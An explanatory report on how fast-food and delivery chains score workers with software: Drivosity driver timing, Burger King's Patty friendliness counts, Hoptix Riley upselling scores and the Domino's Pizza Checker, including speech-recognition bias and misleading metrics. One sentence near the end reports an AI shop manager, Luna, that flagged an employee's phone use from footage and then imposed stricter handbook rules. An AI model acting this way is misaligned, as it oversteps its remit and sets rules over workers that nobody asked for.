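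HustleTime's automatic timing avoids the hazard of drivers pressing a button while they park. In Firefly POS, a restaurant ordering system, the driver presses an "Arrived" button, which becomes available a quarter of a mile from the customer's house. A driver in the Reddit study described trying to hit such a button while parking.

Penalising fast driving probably slows drivers somewhat. But if a store also rewards short total delivery times, rewarding speed on foot won't remove the pressure to drive fast. A store that records both drivers' times on foot and their driving speeds can check whether they drive faster after a slow handover.

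### Competitions, tips and the kitchen's share of the blame

Waite reports, citing the company's website, that stores can "gamify" HustleTime by having workers compete for better scores. On its web pages, Drivosity mostly suggests this for DriveScore, encouraging drivers to "compete for recognition" and promising "friendly competition within your team". But Telematics Wire's *Drivosity celebrates 5 years of driver recognition, announces next-gen certified excellence program* (2025) describes the company's plans for a multi-level scheme in 2026 that would reward efficiency as well as safety. A contest over walking times is harder to defend than one over braking, because someone with a bad knee may lose every week and everyone else has a reason to run on icy steps.

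There is still a reasonable case for timing drivers. Customers get hotter food sooner, and Drivosity argues that they tip better and that drivers who fit in more deliveries collect more tips. This is plausible for one driver on a busy night, but it holds for the whole crew only if there are more orders to deliver, because otherwise the quickest driver takes tips that a colleague would have earned. Drivosity also lets customers follow the delivery on a map so they can be ready at the door, which shortens At-The-Door Time without anybody hurrying.

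For drivers, the best argument for this timing is that the record can show who caused a delay. The supplement to *Driver Safety in Meal Deliveries* cites a report on New York couriers who faced serious consequences for late deliveries even when the cause was beyond their control. Drivosity's To-the-Door Dashboard separates the time the kitchen took from the driver's preparation, the drive and the handover. If a customer complains that a pizza took 50 minutes, the driver can point out that it spent 30 of them in the kitchen.

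That answer depends on when Seatbelt Time starts. Drivosity starts it when the driver accepts the delivery, and CalAmp starts it when the store dispatches the driver. If either happens while the pizza is still in the oven, the driver's time includes the kitchen's last few minutes. A manager whose results depend on kitchen times has a motive to dispatch early. Drivers who often wait at the counter for orders already assigned to them may want to note the times.

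### Signs of a misleading measure

In Scientific American, the management researcher Kirstie Ball puts the general question about workplace data: "Are you measuring what you think you're measuring?" For walking times, a store can often answer it from its own records:

- A driver's times change a lot with the address. If everyone is slow at the same apartment complex, the building is the cause. It is fairer to compare drivers on deliveries to the same building, or at least the same kind of building.
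- The ranking changes when the rota does. If whoever works Friday evening comes last, the number is measuring Friday evening. Shipsy, which sells delivery software, advertises comparing drivers only with others who have the same depot, type of service and shift length. That helps with the shift but not with the stairs.
- One bad delivery decides the average. Eleven handovers of 2 minutes and one of 12 average 2.8 minutes, which makes the driver look 40% slower than usual. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, stays at 2.
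- Times improve while forgotten items and repeat trips increase. The drivers have probably stopped checking the bags.

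## Scoring how warmly workers greet customers

Friendliness can't be measured directly, as time can, so software that scores it has to count something else. Burger King's software counts polite phrases. The chain's headset assistant, Patty, is part of management software called BK Assistant, and most of what it does is unrelated to manners. Durbin reports that it alerts the manager when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke and that workers can ask it how to make a menu item. But the headsets also pick up what workers say to drive-through customers, and the software uses this to calculate a friendliness score for a restaurant or a shift.

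Fisher (2026), in *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru*, describes this as a familiar call-centre practice brought into a restaurant. But while a call normally has one agent, logged in under their own name, a drive-through order may pass through two or three workers. One greets the customer at the speaker, another takes the money, and a third hands over the bag and perhaps says thank you.

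### How far the release has got

Burger King's parent company, Restaurant Brands International, presented the software to investors on 26 February 2026. According to Gizmodo's *Surveillance With a Smile*, a spokesperson said Patty combines "an OpenAI base model" with Burger King's own technology. Tom Curtis, Burger King's president for the United States and Canada, said BK Assistant was running in about 500 restaurants and would reach all 7,000 by the end of the year.

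Durbin's report is more cautious. Burger King was testing the headsets in 500 US restaurants, and the wider BK Assistant platform, an app, would be "available to" all US restaurants later in 2026. A restaurant could therefore have the app without the headsets. Burger King also told Durbin that it was still exploring the use of Patty to improve customer service, so a restaurant could conceivably have the headsets without the friendliness score.

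Burger King does not appear to have announced that it has met its target. In May, Business Insider's *Restaurant employees, meet your new AI coworker* (2026) reported that Patty was at "some" of the chain's drive-throughs, and in late November QSR Web still described technology that Burger King and other brands were using and testing. The figure of 500 restaurants is now more than nine months old. Burger King workers may want to ask which parts of the system their restaurant has switched on.

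### From the headset to the manager

The process starts with the headset microphone. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system activates when a customer pulls into the drive-through and stops when the interaction ends, and that, according to the company, it won't listen to all of employees' conversations. Gizmodo calls Patty "always-listening". They may be describing different functions. A worker can ask Patty for a recipe when no customer is there, so the headset must be able to pick up speech between orders, but Burger King could still count phrases only during orders.

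Next, speech recognition turns the audio into text, and the software searches it for particular phrases. According to Entrepreneur, Patty transcribes and analyses each conversation in real time. Thibault Roux, Burger King's chief digital officer, told The Verge that the company had asked franchisees and guests how to measure friendliness. It used their answers to train the system to recognise phrases such as "welcome to Burger King", "please" and "thank you".

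To compare a quiet shift with a busy one, the software has to adjust for the number of orders, for example by dividing the number of phrases by it. Burger King has not published its formula, and the choice can change which crew scores higher. For example, two crews might each handle 100 orders, with the first saying "thank you" once in each of 80 orders and the second saying it twice in each of 50. The first crew scores higher on the share of orders with at least one phrase (80% to 50%), but the second scores higher on phrases per order (1.0 to 0.8), even though it did not thank half of its customers.

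Several other details would affect the score:

- Drive-through headsets carry speech to the speaker post. A worker at the window talks to the customer directly, and public descriptions of Patty don't explain whether those words count.
- A customer may say "thank you" too. Unless the software keeps the two voices apart, the crew gets credit for the customer's manners.
- Many workers and customers speak Spanish to each other. Every phrase that Burger King has named is English, so "gracias" may count for nothing.
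- "Welcome to Burger King" is a scripted greeting. A worker who says "Hi there, what can I get you?" has greeted the customer just as well, but without using the phrase.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with Burger King's statement to Durbin that the tool isn't about "enforcing scripts". Even if the company doesn't require anyone to use the phrases, the easiest way for a manager to improve the figure is to tell the crew to say them.

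Finally, the manager asks Patty for the figure. Burger King says that the system does not "record conversations", according to a BBC report cited in Moneywise's *Burger King, Starbucks enlist AI ‘assistants’ to memorize recipes and check inventory*. That could be true even if the software transcribes speech live, as long as it discards the audio once it has the text. Discarding the audio is good for privacy and simplifies the legal position on recording, but it makes mistakes harder to correct, because a worker who believes the software missed half of their thank-yous has no recording to play back.

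Burger King counts words in its test restaurants, and in February it was still developing a way to judge tone of voice. HCAMag's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot* reports Roux as saying that the company was "iterating" on ways to capture the tone of conversations. There has been no public sign since then that tone has become part of the score. A bored "thank you" therefore probably earns the same credit as a delighted one, although a worker who reads about an app that judges warmth may reasonably think it assesses tone.

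### Who gets the score

Burger King told Durbin that "it's not about scoring individuals". Roux told Fast Company that the company does not use Patty to analyse individual employees' performance and thinks of it as a kind of coach. Reports about what managers see are mostly compatible with this. Gizmodo writes that a manager can ask for the friendliness score of a location or a shift, and Business Insider describes comparisons between restaurants based on how often staff say "thank you".

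Entrepreneur is the exception in reporting that every interaction gets a score. It also reports that managers can compare these scores with other data. It says Patty "rates employees", which Burger King denies. The two accounts would be consistent if the software scored each order but showed managers only an average for the shift or the restaurant. Software that produces a rate must keep a count for each order at some stage, so the data for each order probably exist even if no screen displays them.

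A shift's friendliness score is also an individual score if one worker takes every drive-through order during that shift. Gizmodo reports that BK Assistant draws on employee schedules and the till system as well as drive-through conversations, so the software already has the information needed to match orders with workers.

Even with two people on the headsets, a manager can often work out the individual figures. Here are three invented shifts in which each worker takes half of the orders:

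| Shift | Workers on the headsets | Friendliness score for the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ana and Ben | 80 |
| Tuesday | Ana and Carla | 74 |
| Wednesday | Ben and Carla | 70 |

Doubling each score gives the sum of the two workers' rates: 160, 148 and 140. Adding these and halving the result gives 224 for all three workers together. Since Ana and Ben account for 160 of that, Carla's rate is 64. By the same method, Ben's is 76 and Ana's is 84. Real shifts vary more than this, but a manager could get fair estimates from a few weeks of rotas and a spreadsheet. Even without doing any calculation, a manager may notice that the score drops whenever Carla is working.

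So Burger King's statement is best read as describing what the company intends. It helps a worker whose manager reprimands them over a shift's friendliness score, because the company has publicly disowned that use. But it doesn't describe a technical barrier to that use, and it didn't come from the franchisees, who employ most of the workers. Roux told Business Insider that the company almost jokes that the product should be called "assistant manager", and judging individuals is a large part of that job.

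The available evidence suggests that a manager can see a friendliness score for the restaurant and for a shift, along with stock levels, equipment faults, customer complaints and progress towards sales goals. It is unclear whether a manager can open the score for one order or filter the results by name. A union representative could find out by asking a manager to show them the screen.

### Two equally polite workers

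Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some voices than with others. The following example shows how this can affect a score, using assumed figures rather than measurements of Patty.

Two workers each serve 100 customers and thank 90 of them. The software recognises 95% of the first worker's thank-yous and 80% of the second's. The first worker therefore scores about 86 (90 × 0.95 = 85.5) and the second scores 72 (90 × 0.80), although they were equally polite.

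The second worker can't close this gap by trying harder. Even if that worker thanks all 100 customers, the software will count only about 80, still below the first worker's 85.5. If the restaurant sets a threshold of 85, the first worker will pass on average despite forgetting to thank one customer in ten, while the second will usually fail even after thanking everyone.

Collecting more data doesn't help either. The luck in a driver's score largely evens out over 20 shifts, but the error here always pushes the second worker's score in the same direction. After 10,000 orders the two scores would still be about 86 and 72, and the manager would be more confident in a difference that isn't real.

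Averaging over the whole restaurant reduces the problem only if every restaurant has a similar mix of voices. Suppose that all the staff at two restaurants thank 90% of customers. At the first restaurant, the software recognises 95% of everyone's phrases. At the second, it recognises 95% for half of the staff but only 80% for the other half. The first restaurant would score about 86 and the second about 79. A district manager might then send a trainer to the second restaurant, even though it differs only in having more staff who grew up speaking another language. Burger King's policy of not scoring individuals would not prevent this.

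A restaurant can test for this problem during a busy period. Each worker says the phrases 50 times into the headset while somebody keeps a tally, and the manager compares the tally with the software's count. With the recognition rates in the example, the software would count about 47 or 48 for one worker and 40 for the other. The test slightly overstates the software's accuracy, because people speak more clearly when they know they are testing a microphone. Dividing a worker's score by their recognition rate roughly corrects it, so a score of 72 with a rate of 0.80 becomes 90. A rate estimated from 50 repetitions can easily be off by ten points, but the test would reveal a gap as large as this one more often than not.

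### How often speech recognition fails

Burger King has not published error rates for Patty, either overall or by accent, so the evidence has to come from other systems. Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken.

A modest word error rate can lead to a higher error rate for whole phrases, especially long ones. If the software gets one word in 20 wrong and the errors are independent, it will transcribe both words of "thank you" correctly 90% of the time, and all four words of "welcome to Burger King" 81% of the time. If it gets one word in five wrong, these figures fall to 64% and 41%. In practice the software should do better than this, because it can expect common phrases and accept near misses such as "welcome Burger King".

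The best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), in which Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with Black and white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so nobody should apply those figures to a product released in 2026. Still, a single average of 27% would have hidden that the error rate was nearly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers.

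Speech recognition has improved for people with speech disabilities, but unevenly. For a competition at Interspeech 2025, a speech research conference, teams built systems to transcribe recordings from more than 500 people with speech disabilities. The winning system got about 8% of words wrong, which is a good result for speech that many people find hard to understand. But the teams were working specifically on this problem and had hundreds of hours of such speech to train their systems on, so a restaurant has no reason to assume that its headsets perform as well. Even a perfect transcript could lack the expected greeting if a worker who stammers blocks on the first sound of "welcome" and chooses a different greeting to avoid it.

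Drive-through noise includes engines, fryers, alarms and colleagues talking nearby. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) gives recent evidence that software can cope with much of this noise. The burger chain's voice AI takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month, and the number that need the crew to step in has halved since January. It can also follow a customer who switches from English to Spanish mid-order. These results seem to weaken an earlier remark by Neil Thompson, a research scientist at MIT. According to MIT News, he told The New York Times that voice AI in fast food was inaccurate often enough to need some human oversight, which reduces the savings.

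Software that counts friendly phrases has clearer audio to work with than an automated ordering system, because a headset microphone sits close to the worker's mouth, while the ordering system has to pick up a customer through a speaker post in the wind. But ordering errors are easier to catch. The system can ask the customer to repeat something, show the order on a screen, or pass the conversation to an employee, and if the order is still wrong, the customer usually complains. When the software misses a worker's "thank you", nobody complains, the manager sees a lower number, and the worker may never learn of the error.

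Noise can also cause speech recognition software to transcribe phrases that nobody spoke. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, fed sounds without speech into Whisper, OpenAI's public speech recognition model. Whisper often produced text anyway, and "thank you" was among the most common results. Burger King has not identified the speech recognition model in its headsets, so Patty may not have this fault, and a developer can filter out many of the false phrases. Any that remained could inflate a score based on thank-yous. If the software added a false "thank you" to one in ten of the orders that lacked a real one, a crew that thanked nobody would score 10.

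### Judging the tone of voice

Software that judges tone analyses the sound of speech, sometimes along with the words. It measures features such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, or learns its own features from the raw audio. Developers train it on clips that people have labelled with terms such as happy, angry or neutral, and it then estimates which label people would give a new clip.

In most collections of natural speech, the labels record what listeners thought they heard, which may not be what the speakers felt. A system trained on these labels can at best predict a listener's impression, and listeners often disagree with one another. Another Interspeech 2025 competition asked teams to sort podcast clips into eight emotional categories. The organisers averaged performance across the categories so that a team couldn't do well just by labelling most clips neutral. Even the leading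 teams scored below 50 out of 100. That is far better than guessing, and newer systems may do better, but a restaurant would be unwise to discipline anyone based on such a system's output.

Noise at a drive-through also changes how people speak. They automatically raise their voices, and their pitch tends to rise too. Anger can have the same effect, so the software may rate a worker talking over an extractor fan as more irritated than a colleague at a quieter station. Workers' ordinary voices also differ. Parkinson's disease can flatten intonation, some autistic people speak with little variation in pitch, and what counts as a warm tone differs between languages and regions.

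An employer might reply that it cares only how workers sound to customers, not what they feel. Predicting how a typical customer would rate a greeting is a much more modest aim than detecting a worker's emotions, and anyone can test the prediction by asking customers. But customers have their own prejudices. If listeners rate the same words as less friendly in a foreign accent, software trained on their ratings will do the same, and the more accurately it predicts their ratings, the more closely it will reproduce the prejudice. An employer would not normally want to mark workers down because some customers dislike their accents.

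The European Union has banned most uses of AI to infer emotions at work because of these problems. Counting words doesn't obviously fall under that ban, so a company has another reason to be precise about whether its system counts words or infers emotions.

### Is a warmth score "sort of pseudoscience"?

Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC criticised warmth scoring as a sort of pseudoscience and said it may penalise workers for their accents or disabilities. Tobin-Miyaji was not referring to Burger King in particular, and both criticisms apply differently to word counts and to judgements of tone.

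Counting phrases is a legitimate way to measure what workers say. Two people with a recording could agree on whether a worker said "thank you" and calculate how often the software was wrong. The criticism that the scoring is pseudoscience applies when the company calls the result friendliness. A worker can say all the right phrases in an unfriendly voice, or remember a regular's order and joke with the children in the back seat without ever saying "please".

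Burger King's consultation with franchisees and guests offers some support for its choice of phrases, since guests presumably know what they like to hear. But it doesn't show that customers find restaurants friendlier when staff use those phrases more often. To show that, the company would have to compare the phrase counts with customers' ratings of individual orders. It would also have to account for how customers behave, since workers are more likely to thank someone who has been pleasant to them. Burger King may have done this privately, but until it publishes such evidence, "courtesy phrase rate" would be a more accurate name for the number.

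The connection may also weaken once people know about the count. A worker who says "thank you" often when nobody is counting may well be friendly, but once a manager starts asking about the figure, everybody says it more, including workers who don't mean it. The number goes up and becomes a weaker sign of friendliness. A crew could probably reach 100 by adding "please" and "thank you" to every order in a monotone, and customers would be no better off.

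The charge of pseudoscience is much stronger against judgements of tone, although it still depends on what the vendor promises. Current evidence doesn't support the claim that software can detect from a worker's voice whether they feel warmly towards a customer. But a vendor that claims only to predict customers' impressions could be right, and could publish results to prove it. The words "warmth" and "friendliness" blur this distinction because they can refer to either the worker's feeling or the customer's impression.

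The second criticism applies to both methods. A word count can penalise an accent because the software fails to recognise the phrase. Tone software can do so even when it recognises every word, because it has been trained to rate some ways of speaking as cold. The word-count fault is easier to find and fix, because a restaurant can count missed phrases and better speech recognition will reduce them. A restaurant can't count tone-scoring errors in the same way, because there is no agreed number of warm greetings to compare the scores with.

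### What a restaurant could gain

Roux justifies the tool by saying, "Guests want our service to be more friendly." QSR Web's *Burger King introduces new manager role, Whopper guarantee policy* (2026) describes two customer service initiatives that the chain launched in July after its leaders gathered feedback. One of them creates a restaurant manager role called Your Way Champions, so a phrase count would be only part of the company's effort to improve service.

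A count of every order has a statistical advantage over occasional visits by mystery shoppers. Suppose a crew thanks 80% of its customers. A shopper who visits four times could easily see anywhere from two thank-yous to four, or 50% to 100%. In a shift of 100 orders, the true count would normally fall between 72 and 88. A manager could use the count to see whether service gets worse during the Friday rush, or whether customers at 11 p.m. get the same greeting as those at noon. Few managers can stand by the speaker long enough to find this out themselves.

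Managers can also use the count to notice good work. They mostly hear about service when somebody complains, so a crew that is polite to 400 customers in a row may hear nothing about it. Burger King told Durbin that it wants managers to be able to "recognize their teams more effectively". Errors do little harm when the count is used for praise, because nobody loses pay if an overcount leads a manager to thank a shift that didn't earn it.

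Some workers may dislike the tool even when managers use it kindly. Ray Camillo, who runs a restaurant consulting firm, told Business Insider that he was "not so sure" employees would embrace being nudged by a system. He thought AI was better suited to forecasting and scheduling than to managing people. On Reddit, some Burger King customers called Patty surveillance and threatened to boycott the chain.

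The safest use of the score is to track one restaurant over time. If the software recognises 80% of a crew's phrases and the crew raises its true rate from 70% to 90%, the restaurant's score rises from 56 to 72. Both scores are too low and the 20-point improvement shows up as 16, but the direction is right. The comparison works as long as the same people wear the headsets and the vendor doesn't change the software. With high staff turnover, the crew may stay the same for only a few weeks. If a worker is replaced by someone equally polite whose accent the software recognises less well, the score will fall, and a manager who doesn't know why may conclude that the new worker is rude.

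## Scoring sales pitches and kitchen work

A sale is easier to verify than a friendly greeting, because the till records what the customer bought. Riley, a system from the vendor Hoptix, records audio and video of workers as they serve customers. It measures how often each worker suggests a larger size or the loyalty scheme, and how often the customer accepts. According to AfroTech, the workers with the most suggestions and resulting sales on Riley's scorecard receive cash bonuses.

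In 2024, at least 100 American restaurants used Riley. AfroTech names Dairy Queen, KFC and Taco Bell, while GZERO Media's *Watching workers*, which draws on the same Forbes report, lists Wendy's instead of KFC. The restaurants were franchises, so even if one Dairy Queen had Riley, another may not have. A newer count and recent news of Hoptix are hard to find, so it is unclear how many restaurants use Riley now or whether it still has that name.

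Arc, which analyses drive-through conversations, is one of the vendors selling similar products. In September its co-founder argued for listening to these conversations in *Your drive-thru isn’t broken; it’s invisible*, which reports that fewer than 10% of orders included a meaningful suggestion (MacLennan, 2026).

### Who made the sale

The software has to identify who spoke before it can give a worker a sales score. Public accounts of Riley don't explain how it does this. It could go by who is logged in to the till, but three people may use one login during a rush. It could link each headset to a name, but workers may swap headsets. It could compare voices with stored samples, though noise makes this harder. It could also use a camera, which shows who is standing at the window but not who is talking to the next car. A mistake can credit the sale to a colleague, who may be competing for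 the same bonus.

Next, the software needs a definition of an offer. "Would you like to make that a large?" clearly qualifies. "Medium or large?" may sell just as many large drinks, but a program could treat it as an ordinary question about the order. The score also depends on which orders are counted, because some leave nothing to offer. If 40 customers in 100 ask for a large straight away and the worker makes the offer to the other 60, the worker scores 60% when all orders are counted but 100% when only orders where an offer was possible are counted.

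It can also be unclear what counts as a success. A customer may refuse the larger size at the speaker and ask for it at the window, or accept it and change back after hearing the price. Till records also don't show what the customer would have bought anyway, so a worker who says "Large?" before the customer has finished speaking will get credit for some sales that needed no persuasion.

### A busy lunch and a quiet afternoon

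Timing greatly affects sales, if MacLennan's figures are right. Generic offers at the end of an order succeed 4% to 5% of the time, while relevant offers made earlier can succeed 20% to 40% of the time. These figures come from a vendor, but they are good enough for an example. Suppose two workers make an offer to every customer. When cars are waiting, they have time only for a hurried offer at the end, which 5% of customers accept. When no cars are waiting, they make a better offer, which 20% accept.

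| | Lunch worker | Afternoon worker |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with cars waiting | 80, of which 4 accept | 20, of which 1 accepts |
| Orders with no queue | 20, of which 4 accept | 30, of which 6 accept |
| Extra sales | 8 | 7 |
| Extra sales per 100 orders | 8 | 14 |

The lunch worker has higher total sales and the afternoon worker has a much higher rate, although they are equally good at selling. AfroTech's description suggests that Riley's bonuses depend on totals, which would favour people with long hours and busy shifts. It would be fairer to compare workers on orders taken when the queues were similar.

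Workers may have good reasons to sell differently at lunch. Axios' *Nvidia and Yum Brands team up to expand AI ordering* (2025) describes a plan for software to count the cars in the drive-through, so that staff could suggest items that are quicker to make when four or five cars are waiting. A worker who did this might lose points under a score that counts only larger sizes.

Regular customers also affect the rate. Suppose 30 of a morning worker's 50 customers have the same breakfast every day and never want anything else, while the other 20 accept 20% of offers. The worker makes four extra sales, a rate of 8%. With only 10 such regulars among the 50, the same worker would make eight, a rate of 16%. Each customer can join a loyalty scheme only once, so a worker who signs up most of the regulars in March will have few people left to sign up in April.

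Luck also affects sales totals. If two equally good workers each take 250 orders a week and sell something extra in an average of 10% of them, or 25, their totals will still differ by seven or more in about one week in three.

Automated ordering also makes employees' sales pitches harder to score fairly. *How KFC and Taco Bell's top technologist is embracing AI and automation* (Kell, 2026) reports that a voice AI takes orders at more than 900 Taco Bells in the United States, partly to increase what customers spend. The company has had to adjust how the AI hands over to employees. If employees mainly get the orders that have gone wrong, their customers will be less likely to agree to a larger drink, and comparing their sales with the AI's would be unfair.

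### Coaching, or too few people

Ken Bianchi, the founder of Hoptix, defends individual scores as a way to coach. He says managers can use them to learn what the best sellers do, teach it to everyone else and see who needs more training. He told Forbes that the "gamification" of selling had "blown me away". The Dairy Queen case study that Chang quotes similarly describes managers listening more closely, training employees and sharing praise.

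MacLennan's best example of a worker whose habits coaching could draw on is Mary, who worked at a Burger King and at a KFC across the street. She knew customers' names and orders, and regulars sought her out at both places. Her employers had no way to identify her most effective habits or teach them to anyone else. Recordings could help with that, though it's hard to see how knowing people's names would still be effective if it were turned into a script.

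Riley has an advantage over a driving score or a count of polite phrases because audio and video clips back up its scores. A manager can check whether a worker made the offer before bringing it up, and a worker who disputes a score can ask to see the clips. They will settle the dispute only if the worker also gets to see clips of the offers that the software missed. The drawback is that the restaurant holds recordings of its staff and customers.

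Alexandra Mateescu's objection about understaffing applies to sales scores. When a colleague is off sick, one person may have to take orders, handle payments and fill bags. In the example above, that person's shift would look more like the lunch shift, with more hurried offers and a lower rate, and coaching won't fix this. Mateescu worries that such surveillance will squeeze workers when there is "hardly anything left to squeeze".

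MacLennan, who sells this kind of software, partly agrees. MacLennan writes that low upselling "isn't a crew problem" because restaurants judge crews mainly on speed and many workers stop trying after hearing "no" so often. A manager can check for understaffing by plotting everyone's upselling rates against the number of people on shift. If all the rates fall when the restaurant is short of staff, it needs another worker more than training. If one person's rate is low at all hours and with all crews, coaching is more likely to help.

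The bonuses also make it harder to fully accept the defence that the scores are for coaching, because they mean the scores help determine what workers are paid.

### Cameras over the food

The best-documented scoring system for kitchen work is the DOM Pizza Checker, which grades pizzas. Domino's Pizza Enterprises announced it in May 2019 for its stores in Australia and New Zealand. Business Franchise Australia's *Domino's launches world-first technology to tackle #1 customer complaint* (2019) presents it as a response to complaints that pizzas didn't look as they should.

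A student's account published as Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *The Secret Surveillance Sauce to Domino Pizza’s Success* explains the steps:

1. A worker puts the cooked pizza on the cutting bench, under a camera.
2. The software identifies the type of pizza and checks that it has the right toppings, spread evenly.
3. If the pizza passes, the software matches it to an order and displays a quality score.
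4. If it fails, a sound and a message on the screen alert the manager, who can accept the result or override it. The system keeps a log even after an override.
5. The customer gets a picture of the pizza, and head office gets the data.

Head office can then score each store. *Domino's AI pizza watcher now a people watcher* (IoT Australia, October 2019) relayed a Sydney Morning Herald report that Domino's would rank stores internally, include the results in a scorecard linked to franchisees' bonuses, and work with stores that fell below a benchmark set by their peers. Don Meij, the chief executive, would not say what would happen to stores that failed to improve. If the benchmark is an average, some stores will fall below it even if every store makes good pizzas.

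Domino's said the checker was for training team members and "not to punish those who make mistakes", according to a column carried by MacSurfer (2019). Workers could still come under pressure even if the company kept to that. A franchisee whose bonus depends on the store's average score has a reason to find out who is lowering it, and can check the rota to see who was making pizzas on a night when scores were low.

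In 2020, Domino's named its store in Gawler, South Australia, the best in the country, with an average grade of 94%. The franchisee, Dhiren Shah, said the checker had "gamified the pizza making process" and encouraged friendly competition between team members and with neighbouring stores. He also used it to identify where staff needed extra training.

By then the checker had graded more than 50 million pizzas. With so many, luck has almost no effect on a store's yearly average, but it can still be unclear why two stores differ. Suppose that plain pizzas average 96 and pizzas with eight toppings average 88, however carefully people make them. A store where three-quarters of the orders are plain and the rest have eight toppings will average 94. A store with the opposite mix will average 90, even though its crew is equally good.

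Scoring a single worker instead of the whole store also requires working out who caused each fault. By the time a pizza reaches the camera, one person may have stretched the dough, another added the toppings and a third taken it out of the oven. Any of them could have caused a bare patch. If the person on the phone entered the wrong topping, the pizza will still pass because it matches the order on the screen, and the customer will be the one to notice the mistake.

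It isn't clear whether a failed pizza still lowers the store's average after the manager overrides the result. If it does, a false alarm counts against the store even after the manager has corrected it.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Domino's added a check on whether staff cleaned the cutting bench as often as its standards require. This check grades the staff's actions rather than the pizza, and it needed only new software for the existing camera. The public accounts of these checks are several years old, so workers in Australia and New Zealand may want to ask which ones still run. The student's account also describes the checker as expanding into the United States, but that is weak evidence that an American store has one.

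### What Yum measures in its kitchens

Yum! Brands, the parent company of KFC, Taco Bell and Pizza Hut, has its own restaurant software, Byte, which combines tills, kitchen and delivery systems, stock control and tools for managing labour. In February 2025, Yum! said 25,000 restaurants were using at least one Byte product. Some may use only online ordering, so the figure doesn't show how many kitchens Byte monitors.

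The kitchen uses of AI that Kell describes in August 2026 concern food and orders, and Kell mentions no scores for individual workers. Automated ingredient ordering has made restaurants run out of items 85% less often. Pizza Hut's software, like the newer Domino's system, now holds orders back from the kitchen until a driver is likely to be available. Stock software can also make work easier. Yum! Brands describes an employee who used to get cold counting stock and now does it in half the time.

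Still, figures about food can be used to judge workers. If a shift sells 400 tacos with 60 grams of beef in each, it should use 24 kilograms. If the stock has fallen by 26, a manager may ask the crew about the missing two kilograms. Somebody may have dropped a tray or overfilled the tacos, or the delivery may have been short. Kitchen times carry a similar risk at Pizza Hut. If the clock starts when the order arrives and the software holds the order for ten minutes, the cooks will look ten minutes slower even though they followed the instructions on the screen.

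KFC also has an "AI restaurant coach", which Yum called "widely scaled" in the same February 2025 announcement. Yum says the coach promotes consistency and saves managers time. There is no public information on whether it compares one worker with another.

The plan that drew the most criticism came a month later. In *AI on the Menu*, Sun announced a partnership between Yum and the chipmaker Nvidia to deploy several AI systems, which Axios reported would reach about 500 restaurants, starting in the second quarter of 2025. One proposed use was software that analyses camera images for "back-of-house labor management through real-time analytics and alerts" (quoted in Wilkins, *Taco Bell Piles on More AI*). Back of house means the kitchen and other areas that customers don't see. Wilkins reasonably read this as surveillance of low-paid staff, but conceded that it was unclear what the software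 would track.

In November 2026, Wilkins went further and wrote that a Yum system was designed to monitor kitchen workers for "things like spillage and kitchen efficiency". Wilkins's only support is a link to the earlier article, which mentions wasted food and kitchen speed in connection with the system that Forbes investigated, evidently Riley. The claim about spillage at Yum may therefore be a mix-up. Yum has announced kitchen cameras that help to manage labour, but there is no public confirmation that its restaurants use them to rate anyone.

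### Breaks and toilet visits

Wilkins also wrote in the 2025 article that corporations now track bathroom breaks, but named no restaurant chain, and firmer reports of a fast-food chain doing this with AI are hard to find. QSR Web lists "time spent completing routine tasks" among the things restaurant technology can track, but timing tasks is different from tracking bathroom breaks.

A silent headset or a camera image of an empty station can also reveal a break, even if nobody set out to record it. Neither shows whether the worker is in the toilet or fetching fries from the freezer. A score can penalise the break even if nobody looks at the gap. Someone who usually takes 30 orders an hour will take 25 if they are away for ten minutes, and a ranking by hourly sales will make them look slower. Excluding time away from the station would fix the ranking, but the restaurant would then have to record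 when people leave and return. It would be simpler not to rank people by the hour.

Camera footage can already be used to monitor what workers are doing, as well as to time their absences. Moneywise reports that at a shop opened in April by the start-up Andon Labs, an AI manager called Luna detected from security footage that an employee was using a phone during working hours, then added stricter rules to the staff handbook. This was a single experimental shop and not a restaurant, but the same kind of software could flag a long break.

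### Assistants that answer questions

Starbucks's Green Dot Assist, introduced in 2025, instead answers workers' questions. It runs on iPads in the store and uses an OpenAI language model to look up Starbucks's own instructions, such as how to make a drink. The company says it saves workers from searching a computer or checking laminated recipes. Baristas gave mixed reports. One said answers could take 10 to 20 seconds or longer, and another said they were inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

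Public descriptions of Green Dot mention no score for workers. With few changes, Starbucks could turn it into a tool that rates them, and baristas might see no difference on their screens. The company would need to store each question with the name of the person who asked it, which a personal login would show. It would also need to choose a measure, such as how often someone looks up the same recipe, and let managers see the results by name.

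Burger King's Patty already answers questions and reports on performance. Inc.'s *Burger King’s new AI assistant is designed to be helpful* describes a company video in which Patty tells the team that they are one order away from their "upsell goal". That goal is for the team, but a restaurant that can attribute each sale to a worker could set the same goal for individuals.

Workers who are unsure what an assistant does can ask whether it stores their questions under their names and whether managers can see them. A new barista who thinks questions count against them will guess at the recipe instead of asking the assistant, and some customers will get the wrong drink.

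## Turning scores into bonuses, warnings and dismissals

A DriveScore of 83 has no consequences for a driver until someone makes a rule for using it. The rule has to specify who sees the score, what period it covers, what the threshold is, what happens to a worker who crosses it and who can overrule the result. Vendors often leave these decisions to their customers, so two stores with the same software can treat the same driving differently.

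Drivosity's screens show every driver's score to the whole crew. With Mentor, the driver and the manager both see the score, but according to FICO only the driver can see exactly where each event happened. This protects the driver's privacy, but it also prevents a manager from noticing if every driver brakes hard at the same junction.

The period can be as short as one trip. Work Truck describes a Linxup product that gives each driver a daily score, based on behaviours the employer selects, and tracks monthly changes in the ranking. Samsara's *Motivating High-Performing Fleets with Driver Gamification* describes rankings that reset every week, so that a driver who does badly one week still has a reason to try the next.

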